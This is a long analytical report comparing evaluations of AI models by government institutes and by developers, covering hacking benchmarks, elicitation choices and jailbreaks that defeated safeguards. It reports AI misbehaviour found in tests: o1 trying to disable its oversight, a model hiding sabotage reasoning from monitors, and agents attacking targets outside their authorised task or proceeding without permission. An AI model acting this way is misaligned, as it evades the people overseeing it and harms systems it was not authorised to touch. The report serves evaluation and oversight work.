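Whether a Chinese model looks cheap can depend on which model it is compared with. CAISI compared V4's costs with GPT-5.4 mini's and found that V4 had a modest advantage. UK AISI compared V4 with Opus 4.5 and found that, on tasks both models always solved, V4 cost $0.28 a task and Opus $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI had excluded American models that cost significantly more per token (the short chunks of text that models read and write) or performed significantly worse on public benchmarks. A buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model needs CAISI's comparison, but it is little help in estimating how much cheaper hacking becomes for an attacker who would otherwise have paid for Opus.

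In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also tested American models in two configurations. It measured their abilities with system-level safeguards off, so that refusals would not lower their scores, and their safety with those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 had no system-level safeguards in either case. Each choice is reasonable by itself, since the first shows the most a model can do and the second shows how it behaves for the public. But together the results credit American models with both the full ability of the unfiltered version and the caution of the filtered one, a combination no ordinary customer can buy.

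### Whether the testers got the most out of the models

Weak elicitation is a more serious problem, because it would make Chinese models look further behind than they are. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not look for settings that suited them. Both institutes also give every model the same token allowance, which CAISI defends as the way to keep comparisons fair. But a model that reasons at length may run out of tokens while it is still making progress, and a real attacker can buy more.

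Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and found that the score depended heavily on the test settings. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that GLM-5.3 at first scored 0.61 points out of 16, far below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80. This contradicted other reports of its hacking skill, so staff read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted anything to the scoring tool. They changed three settings at once, mainly to give the model its own earlier reasoning again at each step, and its score rose to 8.34. The institute could not tell which change mattered most.

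| ExploitBench, share of points won | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | not changed |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | 32.6% |
| CAISI | 21.4%, later 24% | about 61%, best of three tries | 38.1% |
| Z.ai's own figure | none | about 54% | none |

This comparison suggests that CAISI's technique was sound. CAISI had already followed Z.ai's published advice to preserve GLM-5.2's reasoning, and when the Japanese staff made the same kind of change, their result moved to within half a point of CAISI's first figure. CAISI's higher score for GLM-5.3 does not prove that it got more out of the model than Z.ai did, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, and extra attempts raise a score by themselves.

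The flaws used in ExploitBench are all public, along with analyses of many of them, so models may have read about them in training. No setting can remove this weakness. The Japanese institute points out that its results cannot separate remembered attacks from invented ones. The results also do not show that a model could take over a real browser, which has further layers of protection around V8.

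The testers also did not train the models further, which is the most demanding work that an open model allows. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI did not test any version without its built-in refusals, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse. These evaluations are good evidence that CAISI can run large models correctly, build tests that developers have not seen, and notice when a company's claims are too generous. They are weaker evidence that it could do what a well-funded attacker would do with the same model files.

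### Politics and the missing censorship results

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The first evaluation found that DeepSeek's models lagged on performance, cost, security and adoption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Because Lutnick wanted that conclusion, CAISI had a reason to reach it.

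Later results fit this suspicion poorly. CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper than its American rival on most tests, that public hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2, and that GLM-5.3 was strong at hacking. UK AISI, which does not answer to Lutnick, got similar results on GLM-5.2, as did Japan's institute after correcting its settings. Politics seems to have affected what CAISI studied and how ministers presented its findings more than the findings themselves.

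They may also have affected what CAISI stopped publishing. On 13 August 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick to complain that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. His letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) quotes the Action Plan's instruction to study alignment with the party's talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". He asked Lutnick to say by 1 September whether CAISI would test future models for this.

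The published evaluations support his complaint. Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025, was the last model with a published censorship score, and V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had none. The gap began before the June 2026 order that restricted CAISI's publications, since the V4 evaluation appeared on 1 May. The centre may simply have moved its small staff to work on hacking, which had become more urgent after the jump in April, and the words "as appropriate" allow that. NIST still lists malign foreign influence among the subjects that the centre will assess, and CAISI may have continued the tests in private. Lack of skill cannot explain the missing scores, because CAISI already had the questions in four languages and a scoring method.

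### Closed American models

These tests do not show that CAISI or UK AISI could test a closed American model without the developer's help. They cannot copy its weights or check that the version they query is the one the public will get, and they need the developer's consent to test it before release.

The comparisons in these evaluations are only partly independent of developers. In both the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments, CAISI tested American models with their system-level safeguards off. Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell them that way, so CAISI needed the companies' help to get them. Without that help, CAISI could still test a Chinese model on its own servers, but it would have to compare the result with American models that sometimes refuse the task. A refusal counts as a failure on a hacking test, so the Chinese models would appear to be catching up even if they hadn't changed.

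## The 2024 joint US–UK test reports compared with the developers' system cards

In late 2024, CAISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both closed American models, before their release and with the developers' consent. The institutes published a long technical report on each, and they do not seem to have published another joint report on that scale since. Both models are now obsolete, so the scores matter mainly as a record of what the testers could do. Anthropic and OpenAI also published their own accounts of the models, so the institutes' and developers' findings can be compared one risk area at a time.

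The institutes worked together less closely than the word "joint" suggests. Each chose and ran its own tests, though they discussed methods and UK AISI gave CAISI some of its own jailbreaks. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put the word in quotation marks in its headline. CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute, so the reports use the names US AISI and UK AISI.

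### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their report on 19 November. Anthropic's own account is its *Model Card Addendum*. In the table, "June Sonnet" is the earlier version of the same model. The last column sorts the government results into repeats of the developer's test, checks by another method, and new findings. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's safety scale that requires stricter protections.

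| Area | US AISI and UK AISI | Anthropic | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | CAISI: 1,166 questions from LAB-Bench (public), attempts not stated. Below human experts on three question sets, level on one, slightly above on one. UK AISI: results withheld | Better than before on knowledge and skills tests, no figures. ASL-3 not required | Check, plus a finding about software tools |
| Cyber | UK AISI: 47 challenges (32 its own, 15 public), ten attempts. Non-expert tasks 90% (June Sonnet 82%, GPT-4o 52%), apprentice tasks 36% (29%, 0%). CAISI: Cybench (public), 40 challenges, ten attempts, 32.5% (o1-preview 35%) | Better at some kinds of hacking challenge, no figures. ASL-3 not required | Check |
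| Software and AI development | CAISI: nine jobs from MLAgentBench (public), five attempts, average 57% (June Sonnet 46%, GPT-4o 23%). UK AISI: borrowed tasks, mostly three to ten attempts, software engineering 66% (June Sonnet 64%), general reasoning 47% (GPT-4o 35%) | SWE-bench Verified 49% (June Sonnet 33%), internal coding test 78% (64%). ASL-3 not required | Check |
| Safeguards | UK AISI: one jailbreak got answers to 78% of harmful requests at the first try and 98% within five. CAISI: with each of four jailbreaks, at least half the answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness | Refused 89% of toxic requests (June Sonnet 96%), no jailbreak figures | Finding, of a familiar kind |

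The institutes could hardly have repeated Anthropic's published tests of biology and hacking, because Anthropic reported those results only in words. The only test with a score from both sides is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which Anthropic reported 65.0% and UK AISI 60.6%. UK AISI used GPQA to check whether a jailbreak made the model less intelligent, and concluded that it did not, because the model scored 60.1% with the jailbreak. The gap between Anthropic's score and UK AISI's may come from different prompts or different selections of questions, but neither side discussed it.

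The percentages in the table make small differences on hacking tasks look large. The institutes counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, which is reasonable because a real attacker can also try again. UK AISI had only 14 tasks at apprentice level (one to three years' professional experience). The upgraded Sonnet solved five (36%) and the June version solved four (29%). On Cybench, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 challenges and o1-preview solved 14. These results support Anthropic's statement that the model had improved somewhat and was not dangerous, but the tests could not have detected a modest error in that statement.

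When the model failed a task, UK AISI's staff learned more by giving it hints or stepping in when it got stuck. On one expert-level task, the model found two of three security flaws but could not exploit the third even with hints. On an easier task, it could not write a working attack even after staff gave it the right strategy and part of the code. On a third, it made a correct plan but could not carry it out. Anthropic published nothing comparable. Unlike a pass rate, tests like these show which part of an attack a human would have to supply.

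In biology, CAISI gave the model a programming environment with software for analysing DNA. This raised its score on questions about DNA and protein sequences slightly above that of human experts, who also had tools. The result was new to the public, though Anthropic may have known it already. The questions were still far from a test of weapons work, and CAISI noted that they covered ordinary research skills rather than clearly dangerous knowledge.

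All 13 families of software tasks listed in UK AISI's report came from METR, OpenAI, the public benchmark GAIA or the website Sad Servers. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary for general readers, nonetheless calls the tasks "privately developed". Some of METR's tasks were private, but UK AISI adapted them rather than inventing them.

The safeguards tests were the most damaging for Anthropic. UK AISI had built its main jailbreak for the June Sonnet, using a publicly known strategy, and did not adjust it for the new model. When the model acted as an agent, a simple template raised the share of harmful tasks it agreed to do from 13% to 84%. Of the other attacks, one worked better on the upgraded Sonnet than on the June version, and another worked much worse, with success within 20 tries falling from 53% to 19%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards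 would not reliably stop a determined attacker. Anthropic's refusal rates do not contradict this, since they measure how the model responds to toxic requests without an organised attempt to trick it. CAISI also found that the model nearly always refused when CAISI staff asked directly.

CAISI needed Anthropic's help to score the jailbreaks. Its automatic grader was an unreleased version of Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet that does not refuse requests, since an ordinary model might have refused to grade the answers. An existing grading method had given top marks to answers that CAISI's staff thought useless, so they marked 50 answers by hand and rewrote the grader's instructions to bring its marks closer to theirs. The final grader matched their marks exactly on 32 of the 50 answers and came within one point on 47. That agreement is good, but it would probably be lower on new answers, because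 CAISI used the same 50 to improve the grader and to test it.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a report on the model, and OpenAI (2024) published a system card. OpenAI rated each kind of risk from low to critical, based on its own tests.

| Area | US AISI and UK AISI | OpenAI | Type |
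|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | CAISI: the same five LAB-Bench sets, up to 20 attempts on one. Below experts on four, level on one. UK AISI: results withheld | Ten kinds of test of chemical and biological risk, including 350 virology questions (59%) and trials with human experts. Medium risk | Check, weaker than OpenAI's own tests |
| Cyber | CAISI: Cybench, ten attempts, 45% (upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview 35%). UK AISI: 47 challenges, ten attempts, non-expert tasks 79% (upgraded Sonnet 90%), apprentice tasks 46% or 36% (46%) | Over 100 challenges, 12 attempts. High-school level 46%, college 13%, professional 13% (o1-preview 50%, 25%, 16%). Low risk | Check, with a disagreement |
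| Software and AI development | CAISI: MLAgentBench, ten attempts, average 48% (upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview 49%). UK AISI: software engineering 50% (upgraded Sonnet 67%), general reasoning 57% (o1-preview 58%) | SWE-bench Verified 41% (o1-preview 41%). A medal in about 24% of 75 machine-learning contests within ten attempts (o1-preview 37%). Low risk | Check |
| Safeguards | Not tested | Score of 0.72 on a hard jailbreak test (GPT-4o 0.22, o1-preview 0.84). In a public contest, 5–6% of jailbreak attempts succeeded | None |

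OpenAI and CAISI disagreed about whether o1 was better at hacking than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September. OpenAI found that o1 performed about the same or worse, and attributed the drop mainly to o1-preview being better at following instructions. CAISI found that o1 solved every Cybench challenge that o1-preview had solved, and four more. If the two models were equally capable, all four differences would favor o1 by chance about one time in 16, so this is only suggestive evidence that o1 was better.

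The number of steps each side allowed probably explains part of the disagreement. OpenAI limited o1 to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, while CAISI allowed 100 messages with one tool call in each. CAISI also found that o1 kept solving more challenges as it was given more messages, after other models had levelled off. The challenges also differed, since OpenAI left out those that needed only a textbook attack, except at high-school level, while Cybench includes some that human teams solved in a few minutes. OpenAI's figures are for a version of o1 with its safety training, whereas the institutes tested one without the full set of protections.

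Even so, CAISI's higher score gives little reason to doubt OpenAI's low rating. o1 did not solve any Cybench challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes. The UK results were closer to OpenAI's. On UK AISI's tasks, o1 was no better than the upgraded Sonnet, within the margin of error, and it did not solve any vulnerability task that every other model had failed.

UK AISI probably underestimated o1's ability on software tasks. The early version it received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and the institutes changed their agents to recover from these errors. Beyond fixing serious faults, UK AISI did not adapt its agent to get more out of o1. METR did adapt its agent when it tested an early version of o1. According to OpenAI's system card, o1 seemed to do worse than the best public model on METR's tasks with a simple set-up. After METR adjusted the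 set-up, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the simple set-up. METR still thought about 70% of o1's remaining failures were spurious.

More than half of UK AISI's task families came from METR, so METR's experience is a fair guide to what UK AISI missed. One borrowed test, in which a model has to notice that its tools are faulty, accounts for about 7 of the 17 points between o1 and the upgraded Sonnet in software engineering. o1 passed it 24% of the time and the upgraded Sonnet 72%. It is also the test on which a model with trouble calling tools would be expected to do badly.

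In biology, OpenAI's own tests were much more thorough than CAISI's. Both used the same 108 questions about laboratory procedures, which CAISI kept as multiple choice. OpenAI rewrote them as open-ended questions and had 19 scientists with doctorates attempt them for comparison. It also had 46 biology experts compare models' answers with those of human specialists. From these tests, OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and rated the risk medium. CAISI wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk.

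CAISI did rewrite 200 other LAB-Bench questions, on DNA and protein sequences, as open-ended questions. o1 and most of the other models did worse on these than on the multiple-choice versions, which suggests that the listed answers had helped them. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379. This was a useful finding about the benchmark, and the only time in either report that CAISI published results on questions it had substantially rewritten itself.

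The joint report on o1 makes little use of knowledge that only a government has. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency reviewed transcripts of o1's hacking attempts, but the report does not include their opinions. OpenAI wrote that a full test of nuclear weapons risk would need the Department of Energy, because the company had no access to classified information. Neither joint report covers nuclear risk.

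### The same model, tested twice

The upgraded Sonnet appears in both reports, first as the model under test and then, a few weeks later, as a comparison for o1. Comparing its scores across the two reports shows how steady the institutes' results were, although the institutes did not present this as a repeat test.

| Upgraded Sonnet's score | November report | December report |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved within ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% |
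| UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% of 14 tasks | 46% of 13 tasks |
| MLAgentBench, average | 57% | 49% |
| UK AISI's software engineering tasks | 66% | 67% |

Between the November and December reports, two of the four scores hardly moved and two changed by eight to ten points. Some of the change arose because the November figures come from a version that Anthropic had not yet released, and because UK AISI had one fewer apprentice task in December. The fall on MLAgentBench is harder to explain, because CAISI gave agents more messages in December, up to 100 instead of 60. On the eight tasks for which both reports give results, the average fell from 58% to 49%. Changes of eight to ten points are about as large as the leads that the institutes reported for one model over another, such as o1's ten-point lead on Cybench, so those leads should be read with caution.

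Both reports also contain small errors. The o1 report's summary gives o1's score on apprentice tasks as 46%, while the main text gives 36%. The report lists 13 such tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 makes 36%. The figure may be a copying error, since the next paragraph gives 36% as o1's score for finding vulnerabilities. The Claude report's summary gives the best comparison model's score on MLAgentBench as 48%, while the detailed table gives 46%. The o1 report describes nine MLAgentBench jobs but averages the scores from only eight.

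UK AISI disclosed in the Claude report that staff had run some software tasks fewer times than intended and might have counted some technical failures as failures by the model. None of these mistakes changes a conclusion. They look like mistakes skilled people made in a hurry, and CAISI's staff showed they could improve other people's tests by fixing bugs in Cybench and rewriting unclear instructions in MLAgentBench.

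### The limits the institutes admitted

The main limit was time, as the institutes had the models for what they called a limited period, whose length they did not publish. They warned that users would probably find ways to improve each model's performance and, for Claude, more thorough ways to bypass its safeguards. UK AISI wrote that it could not say how capable o1 might be at its best. The Claude report gives both 10 October and 22 October as the model's release date. If 10 October is the date of the version they tested, they had it for at most 12 days before the public did.

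The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* had similarly criticized UK AISI's earlier test of the June version. It inferred from Anthropic's silence that the institute had been given only shallow access, and argued that users with more time could draw out dangerous abilities the testers had missed. By the autumn CAISI had access to at least the version that does not refuse requests, though the report mentions it only as a grader. There is no sign that either institute trained the models further, which OpenAI says it did in some of its own tests.

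The institutes also spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, which may have made the models look weaker than they were. In the first report, they deliberately tuned their agents for Claude to avoid missing a dangerous advance in the model under test, but this makes their comparisons with OpenAI's models less fair.

Both reports include a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or fit for release, and NIST called the Claude findings preliminary. The institutes supplied evidence, and the developers made the safety judgments themselves. Anthropic decided that the upgraded Sonnet did not need ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI rated o1 medium risk overall. This division of roles suited the institutes, which had no power over releases, but it also meant that no company had to explain any disagreement with them.

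### What the tests changed

The institutes gave each company their first findings before its model's release, so the findings could have affected both releases, but nothing in the published documents shows that they did. Anthropic's addendum mentions the joint testing twice but omits its results, including the jailbreaks that UK AISI and CAISI found effective. Its conclusion on ASL-3 rests on the company's own tests. Anthropic may have fixed something privately, but neither side recorded any change to the safeguards after the tests.

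OpenAI's card has one sentence on the institutes, which ends by noting that their evaluations are "not included in this report". The card gives several pages to Apollo Research and METR, including findings that reflect badly on the company. Apollo found that o1 sometimes tried to switch off what it believed was its own oversight, and METR complained that it had no information about the tool formats used in o1's training. OpenAI was therefore willing to publish outside criticism. It may have left out the government results because the institutes planned to publish them separately, or because of the terms of its agreement with them. The public version of o1 was due to have more protections than the one the institutes tested, but OpenAI had already planned these, so they cannot be attributed to the tests.

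The government tests had little visible influence on these two system cards, though they may have had influence that the cards don't show. Unlike these two, system cards from 2025 onward credit government testers with specific discoveries.

### Did the reports only repackage known results?

CAISI used only public test sets in both joint reports: LAB-Bench, Cybench, MLAgentBench and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Anybody with an account could have run the same tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet once Anthropic released it, four weeks before the report came out. Most of the jailbreaks were public or adapted from public ones, and both institutes described the weakness they found as consistent with earlier research on other models. Much of UK AISI's software testing used borrowed tasks. Large parts of the o1 report repeat the Claude report almost word for word, which is normal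 for a testing body but means the second report contains less new work than it appears to.

*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, took the opposite view of the Claude report. It saw "significant shortcomings" in the model's biology and safeguards results and treated them as proof that the institute's work mattered. It overstated the biology results, since the model matched or beat experts on only two of five sets of questions, and those two tested reading tables and handling sequences. Its claim about the safeguards was better supported, but researchers had already found the same weakness in other models.

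A better defence of the reports is that independent results are valuable even when they are unsurprising. Anthropic had published no figures for biology or hacking, so the institutes' figures added to what the public knew. Anthropic had also left OpenAI's o1 models out of its comparison tables, saying that they use much more computing before answering. The institutes ran o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet on the same Cybench challenges with the same number of attempts, and o1-preview solved one more. For o1, CAISI's hacking result differed from OpenAI's, which gave readers a reason to ask how much OpenAI's score depended on its limit of 60 rounds.

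This defence would be stronger if the institutes had run the developers' own tasks. Because the tasks, limits and sometimes model versions differed, neither side could learn much from a gap between their results. OpenAI had over 100 hacking challenges that it could have shared, and CAISI had the engineers to run them.

The two reports are stronger evidence of independent expertise for Britain than for the United States. UK AISI had its own hacking tasks, its own criminal requests written with advice from the Home Office, harmful agent tasks built with the company Gray Swan, and staff who could find exactly where a model got stuck. CAISI showed that it could run and repair other people's tests, which is a real skill but one a good contractor also has. It was only about a year old at the time, and it later built private tests such as PortBench.

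UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models and gave no reason, so outsiders cannot judge the results that might have mattered most. If the institute found an ability that Anthropic or OpenAI had missed, it may well have been in biology, since the British government has specialist knowledge of biological weapons and good reasons not to publish it.

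## What system cards of 2025 and 2026 credit to government testers

OpenAI and Anthropic left the institutes' results out of their 2024 cards for o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 2026 both companies were reporting government findings next to their own, including some unflattering ones. A company has little reason to invent an outsider's criticism of its product, so these reports are good evidence that the testers found something. They are much weaker evidence of what the testers missed, because the company decides what goes into the card.

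### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

In September 2025 OpenAI published an account of its work with the two institutes. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and learned how OpenAI had designed it. CAISI's staff later attacked the released version and found new vulnerabilities. During this work, outside testers and OpenAI's engineers found and fixed security weaknesses together.

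CAISI specializes in attacks on agents, and this is the clearest public case of its staff finding a flaw in an American developer's product. Any customer could have attacked the released version, but CAISI had already learned about the system's design from OpenAI. The case is therefore better evidence of CAISI's skill than of what it could do without the developer.

### Two governments test GPT-5.5

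OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 is the best place to compare the two institutes, because both tested the model before its release. OpenAI gave each institute a version close to the one it planned to launch and another that refused fewer requests. It did not state how long either institute had access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had its versions from 2 to 9 April.

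CAISI worked with other US agencies to test whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios that matter to national security. It found no broad increase in ability over a version of GPT-5 that does not refuse requests. OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% on a set of biochemistry problems, against 31.0% for GPT-5.4, and it almost never picked the one working protein out of five similar candidates. CAISI's test drew on government knowledge of threats that OpenAI lacks, but the system card does not include a score, the number of scenarios or a description of any of them.

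CAISI's hacking results are also reported without numbers. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities. Specialists who probed it by hand found a marginal improvement over the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex. They used the launch version and switched to the less restricted one when the model refused.

UK AISI's results come with figures and margins of error. On its expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded within five attempts on 90.5% (±12.9 points) and GPT-5.4 on 71.4% (±19.8). Those percentages are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. UK AISI called GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on such tasks but added that its lead was within the margin of error, an appropriate caveat for a difference of a few tasks.

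The British tests were harder than OpenAI's. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 tries each, and it reached the ceiling on OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges. In UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the model succeeded in only one of ten attempts, and it failed completely on a simulated industrial control system. The British results fit OpenAI's rating of the model's hacking ability as High, which is below its top level, Critical.

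UK AISI also reported why its tests might overstate or understate the threat. The test networks had no defenders and little monitoring, and the attacker started inside them, so success showed a threat mainly to small, poorly protected companies. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with more money might do better.

The safeguards test had the clearest effect on the product. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI's red team took six hours to find a weakness that defeated the protections on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated the protections several times, but UK AISI could not confirm that the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration fault. So a government finding led a developer to change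 its safeguards, a result nobody recorded in 2024, but the public has only OpenAI's word that the changes worked.

### UK AISI's own evaluation of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided against a general release because of the model's large jump in ability. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. The New York Times reported that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and that it published its own findings six days after the announcement. The introduction to Anthropic's system card has less than a page on external testing.

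Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI took this to mean the recent gains were not limited to one company's models. That conclusion is better supported than any ranking of the two models, because two equally good models given ten attempts each would still differ by two or more successes about 39% of the time.

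In May UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the company network in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six could be chance, but the newer version also finished the industrial control system, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

These results agree with Anthropic's judgment that the model was unusually dangerous, and UK AISI reached them with simulated networks it had built itself. Anthropic has since reported UK AISI's network tests in the system card for Claude Opus 5, alongside five tests that Anthropic chose. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but far behind Mythos 5 at turning software flaws into attacks. Four of the five tests mainly measure how well a model finds or exploits single flaws,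 so UK AISI's networks help show whether it can link many steps together.

### Did UK AISI find several flaws and CAISI none?

In July 2026 Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Fable is Anthropic's model for general use, and the forum review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that, in that later version, it is the same model as Mythos with extra filters. Transformer concluded that UK AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook.

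Other accounts support the British half of the claim for GPT-5.6. Callahan (2026), in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, reports that UK AISI found more than one weakness that worked across many kinds of request and let the model develop attacks on software by itself. OpenAI ran automated searches for such weaknesses that used over 700,000 hours of computing, or about 80 years on a single older Nvidia chip. UK AISI may have found its weaknesses before OpenAI finished searching, but either way a much smaller team found problems that OpenAI was looking hard for.

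UK AISI also studied how easily a supervisor could catch misbehaviour by Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. Forkast, a news site about AI agents, reports that software watching only the model's actions was significantly less reliable than software that could also read its reasoning. When Sol continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it in 76% of cases. A count of vulnerabilities would omit this finding because it concerns the model's behaviour.

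The American half of the claim is harder to interpret. CAISI had found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent a year earlier, so it can do this kind of work. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI credited CAISI with assessing the model's capabilities, which is different from breaking safeguards. CAISI also seems to have tested Mythos shortly before the government took the model offline. Transformer reports that Chris Fall, CAISI's head, was briefed on the model's technical abilities during that dispute, so CAISI's results may have gone to officials without appearing in a system card.

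Transformer's count is therefore good evidence that UK AISI is better at finding weaknesses that developers acknowledge, or at least spends more effort looking for them. It does not show that CAISI "overlooked" anything, because it does not establish that CAISI was looking for the same flaws. CAISI also had a much smaller budget, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

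### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of a developer's own test

Government testing added most to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September. UK AISI tested how well Astra stays within the limits of a task and how easily people can monitor it. Unlike earlier OpenAI cards, this one has no British results on hacking ability or safeguards. UK AISI had paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its July incident, which probably explains part of the gap.

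The two sets of results support different conclusions about staying within limits. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the task to see whether the model would attack it. GPT-5.6 Sol had mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort, but Astra never did. In its summary of the card, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

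UK AISI ran Astra through simulations of a hard hacking test. In the simulations, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When UK AISI told it more explicitly that the internet was off limits, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often asked the user for permission first, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

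The difference probably comes from what each side had seen go wrong. OpenAI built its test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. UK AISI's test resembles its own accident, in which agents attacked a real software project. Astra passed OpenAI's test and failed UK AISI's. A company that writes all its own tests will mostly look for failures it already knows about, so an outside tester with different experience is useful even if its engineers are no better than the company's.

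The card has no figure for Sol on the British test, so the results do not contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra is an improvement. But they show that Astra is less reliable than OpenAI's zero suggests. UK AISI cautioned that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and was sometimes right about why. If Astra attacks only targets it knows to be fake, the 12% is much less worrying. UK AISI was running further experiments to find out whether it does.

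OpenAI mentioned none of this in the seven points that open the card. Six days later it revised the alignment section to warn that a test without failures does not prove that a model is reliable. It did not link the revision to UK AISI's results, and the card mentions no change to the model in response to them.

UK AISI and OpenAI mostly agreed on monitoring. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. UK AISI measured how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. It used competition mathematics problems and estimated how long a person would need for the hardest ones that the model gets right half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI had noticed the same change and referred readers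 to UK AISI's estimate of its size.

UK AISI also found that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. Ordinary users see these summaries instead of the full reasoning, and UK AISI had planned to use them to monitor models during its own hacking tests. Its new safety precautions therefore depend partly on a service that OpenAI controls.

The institute wrote that it had little time, and it could not finish the tests of Astra acting as an agent under monitoring. It therefore made no claim about whether Astra actually evades monitors.

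| Model and subject | Government result | Developer's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, biology | CAISI: no broad increase over GPT-5 | 32.3% on biochemistry, GPT-5.4 31.0% | Agreement |
| GPT-5.5, attacks on networks | UK AISI: one success in ten on a 32-step attack | 14 of 15 scenarios completed at least once | British test harder |
| GPT-6 Astra, attacks outside the task | UK AISI: 60 of 499 runs | None | Disagreement |
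| GPT-6 Astra, obeying instructions about how to write its reasoning | UK AISI: 93%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% | 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens | Same direction |
| GPT-6 Astra, mathematics without written reasoning | UK AISI: 30.9 minutes, GPT-5.6 Sol 3.6 | No time estimate of its own | New figure |

Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos 5 but did not give it the next model, Mythos 5.1, before release, so there is no government result to compare with Anthropic's own. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that the test does not predict real behaviour.

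### Nonprofit and commercial testers in the same cards

Private testers appeared in system cards as early as the government institutes and have contributed about as much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what companies had tested by July 2025, credits METR with extra tests of OpenAI's models on autonomy and AI research, and Apollo Research with testing for Anthropic's first full alignment assessment.

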